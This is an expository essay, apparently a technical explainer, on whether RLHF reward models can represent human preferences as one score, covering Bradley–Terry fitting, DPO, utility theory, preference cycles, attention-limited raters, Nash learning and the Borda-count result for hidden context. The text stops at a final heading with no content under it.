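# Can a reward model be treated as a scalar function when human decisions depend on more than the text it scores?

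## What does a reward model do, and what is assumed in treating it as a scalar function?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers use this score to train a language model, adjusting it so that its answers score higher. The method suits tasks where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but cannot write down a rule for doing so, such as picking the clearer of two explanations or the kinder of two replies.

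Researchers call the wider procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. For most of the field's history, the reward came with the task, as points do in a video game. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had used RLHF to train the model, and many leading chatbots since then have been trained with some version of the method.

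It is disputed whether a number computed from text can stand in for human choices. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argued that the decisions behind the number depend on things outside the text, and that a reward model is at best a compression of those decisions.

### From a choice to a score

The modern method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a software agent's behavior. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data and treated the reward as a hidden quantity that explains people's choices.

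Five years later, OpenAI applied the idea to general instructions in a model called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method, which became the standard recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reward model was itself a language model, with the final layer, which picks the next word, replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce answers with high scores.

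The middle step is in dispute. Lambert (2026) gives a good example of it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Answer A bluntly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Answer B opens with sympathy and suggests one quick run-through. Suppose raters choose B in 75% of comparisons. What scores should the two answers get?

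The usual way to decide is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and assumes that the probability of choosing B over A is B's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score and $x$ is the prompt, this becomes

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}.$$

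Solving for the difference in scores gives

$$r(x,B) - r(x,A) = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The right-hand side is the log odds of the choice. A 75% preference has odds of 0.75 to 0.25, or three to one, so the scores differ by ln 3, about 1.10. The difference is zero for an even split and about 2.20 for a 90% preference. A difference in Elo points predicts the chance of winning a chess game in the same way.

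Nobody hands the reward model these percentages. It has to recover them from single choices, and it does so by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})\right).$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's choice. (The 2023 paper prints the formula with the two scores swapped, which would train the model to get the order wrong, but the textbook prints it correctly.) In the presentation example, equal scores produce a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. With B ahead by 1.10, each comparison that B won contributes 0.29 and each one that A won contributes 1.39, for an average of 0.56. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average to 0.80, because the quarter of comparisons that A won now produce a much larger loss. The average is lowest when the gap is exactly ln 3, which is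 about 1.10.

A reward model with enough data and capacity reproduces how often raters chose each response in its training set. It would learn the same gap between the scores of A and B whether three quarters of the raters always preferred B and the rest always preferred A, or every rater chose B three times out of four.

Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt affects the predicted preference. If A scores 1.00 and B scores 2.10, adding 50 to both changes neither the probability that a rater prefers B nor the loss. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore doesn't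 show that the poem is the better answer. The InstructGPT researchers used this freedom to shift their scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged zero. Doubling both scores, however, does change the prediction, because it widens the gap from 1.10 to 2.20 and raises the probability that a rater prefers B from 75% to 90%.

### What training does with the score

Once the reward model is ready, the raters drop out. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score applies to the answer as a whole. Developers also hold the model close to its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. The standard objective is

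$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $y$ is an answer it writes, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has moved from the second. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their own method:

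$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing each term by the total over all answers to the prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies each term and the total by the same factor, which cancels, so the constant has no effect on the trained model either.

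The formula also shows how strongly the gap affects the trained model. At the optimum, the odds of answering B rather than A are the starting model's odds multiplied by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$. In the presentation example, the odds triple when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, they increase by a factor of 59,049, and a preference that appeared in three choices out of four becomes close to a rule. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it amplifies an error in the gap in the same way, so it matters what the gap means.

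Rafailov and colleagues show that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Their method, DPO, still assumes the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. It also still gives each answer a score, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Dropping the separate reward model saves a good deal of engineering, but it doesn't settle whether a scalar function of the text is adequate when human decisions depend on more than the text.

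Reward models trained on human preferences are still in use, although much of the attention since 2024 has shifted to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program can supply the reward. Lambert, in the edition of 29 November 2026, places preference training alongside it as the stage that handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that popularised training on checkable answers, ends with a stage that combines such rewards with preference-trained reward models. Developers now also prompt language models to judge answers or grade them against a written checklist, but on tests built for reward models, such judges tend to do worse than existing reward models. A comparison labelled by an AI costs less than a cent, against a dollar or more for a human one, but developers still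 use human data.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also suggests that preference-trained reward models serve a purpose that newer methods do not yet cover. In its experiments, training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on checkable mathematics did. But continued progress on open-ended tasks required a reward model. With an automatic checker, that progress levelled off regardless of the prompts used. The study used small open models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest systems.

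### The 2023 claim

The objection comes from Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. His co-authors on the 2023 paper, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick, work on the social and legal side of the subject. Lambert also makes the argument, more loosely, in an essay for his newsletter, Interconnects. Both versions depend on a distinction between costs, rewards and preferences.

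In control engineering, a cost is a formula that the engineer writes down and the controller minimises, such as the distance between a robot arm and its target. A reward comes from an environment or a game, and the designer need not know its formula in advance. Both are fixed functions, so the same action in the same state always returns the same value. Lambert and colleagues argue that preferences are different because they drift as people gain experience. RLHF applied the optimisation methods that engineers had developed for costs and rewards to preferences without accounting for this difference.

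In the disputed passage, they write that a reward model tries to map the text on the screen to a number, but "dynamics not captured in the problem specification influence the true decision". The problem specification is the set of inputs, outputs and assumptions the designer has written into the learning problem. The omitted dynamic they cite is a shift in a rater's preferences over a long run of examples. They conclude that modelling preferences is "at best compressing a multi-reward environment to a single function representation".

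Lambert compares modelling preferences as a scalar to fitting one function to a "multi-reward environment", which has several reward functions "with no labels on which reward function is active". For example, a driving game might sometimes reward speed and sometimes safety. A log of the game would record each move and the points it earned, but not the rule in force at the time. If overtaking on a bend earned ten points on one occasion and none on another, a function fitted to the log would still have to give that move one value.

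The contrast with rewards is slightly overstated. Rewards are random in many reinforcement learning problems (a slot machine is the textbook case), and the algorithms handle this by maximising the average. The Bradley–Terry model also allows for variation in human choices. It gives only the probability of each choice, so a rater who picks B today and A tomorrow does not contradict it. Systematic variation would cause problems, where the choice depends on the hour, the person or the circumstances in a way that the text does not record. The claim is best read as referring to this kind of variation.

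Lambert and colleagues use "assumption" for premises that a theoretical literature states openly and "presumption" for premises that come in with common practice. Their Presumption 2, which they think practitioners rely on, is that reward functions, or notions of optimal utility, remain just as effective as a target for optimisation when users' preferences shift over time and across contexts.

This premise is about effectiveness, and it could hold even if preferences drift all the time, provided the drift is small or averages out. The 2023 claim is inferred from the history and structure of the method. The paper does not measure how large the drift is, and it lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences as a question for future research.

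Lambert has since changed the wording. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the textbook, now says that preference modelling compresses "a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". This is a different problem from that of a multi-reward environment, where several reward functions apply at different times and it is unclear which one is active. A multi-dimensional landscape can stay fixed and still contain more than one number can represent. The same textbook calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, so Lambert evidently thinks a score can be a poor description of what people want and still be a good tool for training.

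### Scalar, function, text

To treat a reward model as a scalar function of text is to make three assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

Treating a reward model as a scalar function assumes that one number is enough to represent a preference. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. One answer can be more helpful but less honest than another, and the score has to rank one of them higher. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions under which a single number can represent someone's preferences, and Lambert thinks essentially none of them hold in RLHF.

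Treating a reward model as a scalar function assumes that the same text always deserves the same score, regardless of who judges it or when. This assumption did not hold in the InstructGPT project, which asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore have correctly ranked the same two answers to a dangerous request in opposite orders in the two phases. The raters who produced the training data also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in what people want.

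Treating the reward as a function "of the text" assumes that the prompt and answer contain everything the judgement depends on. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Early in the project they also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The same toxic paragraph does damage in a customer-service chatbot but may be useful to someone training a toxicity filter. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A developer can in principle correct for it by adding the missing input, but that does not help when an answer's merits cannot be measured on one scale.

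Fitting a reward model usually also assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that once the scores are fixed, knowing one choice doesn't help predict another. Developers add up the losses of the individual comparisons, and that sum gives the correct likelihood of the data only if this assumption holds. The InstructGPT researchers found early that it did not hold for their data. A rater who ranks nine answers to one prompt produces 36 pairs, and those pairs are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

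That remedy deals with pairs that share a prompt, but not with any link between one prompt and the next in the same rater's working day, where Lambert and colleagues suspect a problem. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so it does not depend on when each choice was made. If a rater's taste changes between the first and last comparisons of the day, the reward model still fits one set of scores to both.

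## When can a set of comparisons be represented by one score?

Economists asked this question long before anyone trained a reward model. Their best-known answer is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1947. It deals with gambles, which economists call lotteries. A lottery might be a 25% chance of getting answer A and a 75% chance of getting answer B. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

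- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: an agent who prefers L to M also prefers a coin flip between L and N to a coin flip between M and N, and the same goes for any other odds.

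An agent who satisfies all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some function, called utility. In the proof, the best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability at which the agent considers it equally good as a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 60%, the utility is 0.6. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

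Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite set of answers. The other two axioms make average scores meaningful, which matters for RLHF because training maximises the expected score of the language model's answers.

Lambert and colleagues write that the theorem in theory "gives the designer license to construct such functions", but they list reasons to doubt that it applies to RLHF. Preferences may stop being transitive or comparable as the setting gets more complex, and the number and layout of the options can change what people pick. Completeness had already failed in the 2017 experiments, where people couldn't compare some of the video clips.

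Even where the axioms hold, the theorem covers one agent at one time. If two raters both satisfy the axioms, each has a utility function, but the theorem doesn't put the two functions on a common scale. Multiplying one rater's utilities by ten doesn't change that rater's choices, but it can reverse the ranking produced by adding the two raters' utilities. The same problem arises if one rater's preferences change between Monday and Friday.

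The utility theorem can't justify a reward model's scores, even for an ideal rater, so the scores need a separate condition. RLHF infers the size of a preference from how often people choose the other way, not from their choices between gambles. But an agent who satisfies the theorem's axioms and prefers B to A picks B every time. The log odds of that choice are infinite, so no finite Bradley–Terry scores fit it.

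### The cycle test

In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, raters chose answer B over answer A 75% of the time, which gives a score gap of ln 3. If a third answer, C, also beats B 75% of the time, C's score must be 2 ln 3 above A's, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose C over A 90% of the time. If they actually do so 75% of the time, no three scores fit the data, because C's score would have to be both ln 3 and 2 ln 3 above A's. The majorities still rank the answers consistently, with C best and A worst.

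Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition. Write $\ell_{ij}$ for the log odds that raters choose answer $i$ over answer $j$. Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce every choice probability exist if and only if

$$\ell_{i_1 i_2} + \ell_{i_2 i_3} + \dots + \ell_{i_K i_1} = 0$$

for every cycle, meaning every chain of compared pairs that ends at the answer where it began. (The result assumes that no pair is unanimous and that some chain of comparisons links any two answers.) One direction is easy. If each $\ell_{ij}$ is a difference between two scores, then each score in the sum appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels. For the other direction, pick any answer and give it a score of zero. Score every other answer by adding up the log odds along a path to that reference point. If all cycles sum to zero, every path gives the same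 total, so the scores are well defined.

In the example, the cycle from C to B to A and back to C sums to ln 3 + ln 3 − ln 3, which is about 1.10. The sum would have been zero if C had beaten A 90% of the time.

A weaker requirement is that the scores put the majority's choice higher in every pair, without matching the percentages. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that such scores exist, ties aside, if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives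 all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals also have cyclic preferences. In 1969, Amos Tversky described one way this could happen. For example, a rater might care most about accuracy but overlook small differences in it, and pick the shorter answer when two seem equally accurate. If A is slightly more accurate than B and B slightly more than C, while A is the longest and C the shortest, this rater picks C over B and B over A. But the rater picks A over C, because the difference in accuracy between them is big enough to notice.

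### Close pairs and hidden differences

The log odds can fail to add up even if all raters would agree on the same scores after enough thought. Xing traces this to attention. A missing paragraph is obvious at a glance, but a subtle factual error might take ten minutes to find, and raters rarely have ten minutes. In the model, the observed log odds for a pair are

$$\ell = d + m\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would report after weighing everything relevant. The nonnegative attention multiplier $m$ scales the effect of that difference on the rater's choice. The default $d$ is a pull towards one option that is unrelated to $\Delta$, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. The equation's form comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people acquire less information where it takes more effort to get. Xing treats the equation as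 a simplification motivated by this theory, and derives it exactly only for a special case.

Suppose raters choose one answer 55% of the time, which is log odds of about 0.2. The true gap between the answers may be 0.2 and be fully reflected in the raters' choices ($m = 1$). Xing calls such a pair hard because close. The true gap could also be 4, with only 5% of it reflected in their choices ($m = 0.05$), for example when a fluent answer contains a dangerous mistake. That pair is hard because hidden. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs the same gap of 0.2.

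If $m$ is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, this does no harm to the ranking, since all the gaps shrink by the same factor. The trouble starts when attention differs between pairs. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Raters find it very easy to see what is wrong with C when it appears next to B, and harder in the other two pairs. With $\varepsilon$ standing for a small positive number, the pairs look like this:

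| Pair | True gap | Attention | Observed log odds | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

All three majorities favour the better answer. But the cycle from A to B to C and back sums to ε + 5ε − ε, or 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so for small log odds the Bradley–Terry fit is an ordinary least-squares fit. Set C's score to zero, call the other two $a$ and $b$, and sample the three pairs equally often. The fit then minimises

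$$(a - b - \varepsilon)^2 + (a - \varepsilon)^2 + (b - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $2a - b = 2\varepsilon$ and $2b - a = 4\varepsilon$, so $a = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $b = 10\varepsilon/3$. The fit ranks B above A, although A is better and a majority of raters said so. This happens because the fit spreads the surplus of $5\varepsilon$ evenly around the cycle, and each pair's share, $5\varepsilon/3$, is larger than A's narrow lead over B.

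The reversal also occurs with larger preferences. At ε = 0.4, A beats both rivals about 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, and Xing finds that the exact solution still ranks B above A. When every pair is sampled equally, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their average win rate (which voting theorists call the Borda count), and B's average is 64% to A's 60%.

When the cycles don't sum to zero, the ranking also depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected. For example, if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the least-squares solution ranks A first again.

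More labels of the same kind don't solve this. When attention is low, the number of labels a learner needs to tell whether a true gap is positive or negative grows as one over the square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number needed. This assumes the learner knows how attentive the raters were. When their attention is unknown, Xing shows that any set of true rewards can fit the observed choices exactly with suitable defaults.

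Comparisons can pass this test even when raters' choices depend partly on formatting. If raters give every bulleted list the same small bonus, the log odds still sum to zero around each cycle, because the bonus behaves like part of the score. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will include the same bonus in its scores.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take, and reanalyses an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Their choices carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size; people took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest gaps. This is a start, but judging tilted bars is very different from judging text. A rater who misses a hidden error in a text might decide quickly and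 confidently, and response time would then be misleading.

### How often should we expect cycles?

Liu and colleagues have a result that sounds fatal for reward models. With at least three raters, the probability that a set of answers contains a Condorcet cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. (It is easy to get this the wrong way round. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe it as what happens when the pool of annotators grows, but the theorem is about adding answers.)

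The simplest version of the theorem assumes each rater picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. A more general version lets some answers be more popular than others, within fixed bounds. Neither version requires any rater to be irrational. But the conclusion is only that at least one cycle exists among the many triples in a large set of answers. With three raters ranking at random, a given triple has a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of forming a cycle. A hundred answers contain 161,700 triples, so we should expect about 9,000 cycles and about 153,000 triples that can be ranked consistently.

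If rankings are random, the share of cyclic triples rises only from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% with an unlimited number. In a separate simulation with three answers, Liu and colleagues drew the proportions of the six possible rankings at random and found that about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic. These figures assume that raters share no preferences. Real raters mostly agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish, and any such agreement should make cycles rarer.

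So the theorem means that no reward model can agree with the majority on every pair of answers a language model could write. I doubt anyone expected one to, and the theorem doesn't help much in estimating how often a reward model will be wrong.

Dong and colleagues instead study which answers a reward model can distinguish. A reward model turns each answer into a list of features and computes the score from those features, so two answers with the same features get the same score. The paper splits the model's excess loss, which is the loss beyond what would remain if the choice probabilities were known perfectly, into two parts. One part comes from features that are too coarse to distinguish answers that people do distinguish. The other comes from preferences among the distinguishable answers that no single score can reproduce. Richer features reduce the loss from coarseness, but they can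 also reveal preference cycles that the coarser features had hidden.

In experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, Dong and colleagues found that the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This doesn't show that cycles make rich features harmful. If the richer features include the coarser ones, as the main argument assumes, the scoring step can ignore the extra ones and do at least as well. The intermediate optimum is therefore probably due partly to how the scores were fitted. Splitting the loss is still useful, because it shows that a bigger network can't remove the part that comes from cycles.

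### Comparing answers without scoring them

When one score per answer can't represent the comparisons, a developer can instead train a model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences because it can give any probability to any pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this approach as a new direction in theoretical work, which had mostly relied on models that impose transitivity.

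The difficulty is what to do with the predictions. In a cycle there is no best answer to train towards. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the task into a game. Two language models each answer the same prompt, and each tries to write the answer that people would prefer. The goal is a model that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

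When both players use this strategy, neither can gain by changing it, so it is a Nash equilibrium. In Condorcet's example, the solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any rival strategy then wins only half of the comparisons. In Xing's example, the solution is always to give answer A, because A beats both alternatives. The equilibrium is therefore correct in this example, unlike the Bradley–Terry fit.

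Liu and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When there are no ties, the equilibrium is to give one answer every time if that answer beats every other by a majority, and to mix several answers otherwise. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, which economists use for players who choose better options more often but not always.

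Mixing answers has some appeal when people disagree. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of nearly equal size. A reward-maximising model without a penalty always gives one group's answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch entirely to another, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly. Munos and colleagues also argue that a pairwise model depends less on which comparisons the developer collected, since the probability that people prefer A to B doesn't depend on how often they are asked to compare them.

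But a pairwise model has to compare 120 pairs to rank 16 answers, while a reward model only has to produce 16 scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pairwise model's preference can also change when the two answers swap places. Training requires an opponent as well as the pairwise model that compares the answers. In the classic algorithms, the opponent is a mixture of all past versions of the model being trained, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm whose opponent is a single blend of the current model and the original one.

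There is little evidence that this approach produces better language models. Munos and colleagues tried it on text summarisation, with another language model as the judge. Their best variant beat an ordinary RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons, but some other variants lost to the RLHF model. They say the experiment wasn't meant to show that one method is superior.

Zhang and colleagues have a design that needs less computation because the model reads each answer only once. It gives each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score, and a fixed formula turns two lists into a preference. Swapping the answers exactly reverses the preference. The researchers tested the model on cycles they constructed by switching criteria between pairs, for instance by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. It predicted every comparison correctly, while ordinary reward models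 got between 50% and 63% right. No scalar score could have done much better than 63%, since any ranking of three answers gets at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong.

On less artificial data the advantage mostly disappears. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, the new design gained 7.4 points with a model of 2 billion parameters but only 1.3 points with one of 8 billion. These gains aren't evidence of cycles, because a scalar can in principle get any single pair right. When Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of model to train a chatbot, the new design produced higher raw win rates but also longer answers. After they corrected for length, the ordinary reward model did better in ten of the twelve settings they report.

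None of these methods deals with hidden differences. Xing notes that a pairwise model can learn what raters chose, including any cycles, without learning what they would have chosen had they noticed more.

### Are real cycles large enough to matter?

The best measurement so far comes from Xing's study of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The public dataset has 57,477 of these contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

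Xing then split the log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log odds. Some of that is bound to be chance, since even votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model will show small cycles in a finite sample. To estimate how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the data and simulated the votes 2,000 times from those scores. The simulated cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in 20. The probability of it reaching 4.2% or more was 0.008.

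The data probably contain cycles, but the result depends on how ties are counted and which pairs are included. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side raises p to 0.06, and if sparsely compared pairs are also included, the effect is no longer significant.

It's also unclear whether attention is the cause. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but that result wasn't significant on its own. There was no excess on mathematics, where answers are about as hard to check. Xing also acknowledges that pooling many prompts and voters can produce cycles by itself.

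After allowing for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Condorcet's example, with its two-thirds majorities, loses 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much. Predicting 50% when the truth is 52% would lose about 0.0013 bits, an error of about 0.085 in log odds. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, training would turn that error into a factor of 2.3 in the odds between two answers, far smaller than the factor it would produce from a 75% preference. On these numbers, cycles could flip the order of two nearly equal answers and would rarely matter otherwise.

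However, Chatbot Arena ranks language models, while a reward model ranks answers. A language model's win rate is an average over thousands of different questions, and averaging could hide cycles among the answers to a single question or create cycles that no single question has. The figure of 0.0013 bits therefore describes leaderboards and is only weak evidence about reward models.

Ordinary preference data can't easily show whether human preferences contain cycles. If a dataset has only one pair of answers per prompt, no cycle can appear within a prompt, whatever the raters prefer. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers at once, but a ranking is transitive by construction, so no single rater's ranking could reveal a cycle even if that rater's preferences contained one. A proper test would need at least three answers to the same prompt, with many raters judging each pair separately.

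## What does one score learn when several reward functions produced the labels?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, in an idealised case, a single function fitted to labels from several reward functions, with no record of which one produced each label, ranks answers exactly as a well-known voting rule would. Lambert's essay in Interconnects doesn't work out what such a function would look like.

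They start from a utility $u(a, z)$. Here $a$ is what the reward model can read, namely the prompt and the answer, and $z$ is the hidden context, everything else that affects the rater's choice. With $z$ fixed, $u$ is an ordinary reward function, so $z$ is the label missing from Lambert's environment. A rater picks the answer with the higher utility, or flips a coin if the two are equal. The data don't contain $z$, so the reward model has only an average over contexts to learn from:

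$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z[u(a,z) = u(b,z)].$$

The hidden context can be several quite different things:

- The rater. Developers pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model doesn't see who made which.
- The objective. One batch of raters may have had instructions to pick the more helpful answer, and another batch the less harmful one.
- The occasion. A person's choices may vary with the day of the week or, as Lambert and colleagues suspect, over a long run of examples.
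- Error. A rater may misjudge each answer by some random amount.

### A score that counts votes

The voting rule is the Borda count, the average win rate from the cycle examples. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks one answer above another exactly when its Borda count is higher. They assume unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

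The result follows from what happens at the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss. There, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, which works out to

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for answer $a$ if it is compared once with every other answer. The right side is the number it actually gets on average. Adding ½ to both sides, as if $a$ had also been compared with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more actual wins on average must have a higher score.

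The scores match each answer's total wins, but they can be far off for a particular pair of answers if errors in the opposite direction on other pairs make up the difference.

Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so in those datasets the Borda count is the majority vote. Any averaging over more answers happens indirectly, because a neural network gives similar scores to similar texts. The theorem is a good guide to what the loss function favors, but not an exact description of a trained reward model.

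If some answers turn up in comparisons more often than others, they count for more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups. One group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the best average. But raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% is enough to put the first answer on top, even with unlimited data. (The first two answers are nearly tied head to head, so it doesn't take much to swap them.)

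### Two cases where the vote looks wrong

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Answer P explains the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, and answer Q covers something else. Suppose 80% of users are well off and value P at 0 and Q at 1, while the other 20% need the grant and value P at 10 and Q at 0.

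P has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and Q has 0.8. But Q wins 80% of the comparisons, so the fitted score puts Q ahead by ln 4, about 1.39. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of Q over P by 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students valued P at 10,000 instead of 10.

If each user instead chooses with random error, according to the Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, Q still beats P 58% of the time and scores 0.34 higher.

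A scalar function of the text could handle this case by giving P a score of 2 and Q a score of 0.8, their average utilities. If users rated each answer on a common utility scale and the developer fitted those ratings by least squares, the fit would converge to these averages. The comparisons lose this information because they record which answer each user preferred but not by how much.

The other case involves only rankings. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 55% of the vote, so its Borda count, the average share of votes it wins against the other answers, is also 55%. But B wins 45% of the vote against A and all of it against C, so its Borda count is 72.5%. The Bradley–Terry fit scores B 0.53 above A and 1.52 above C.

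| Pair | Raters who chose the first answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

As in Xing's example, the fit contradicts a majority preference even though there is no Condorcet cycle. It puts A and B in the wrong order because doing so lets it fit the other two pairs more closely.

### Raters can gain by lying

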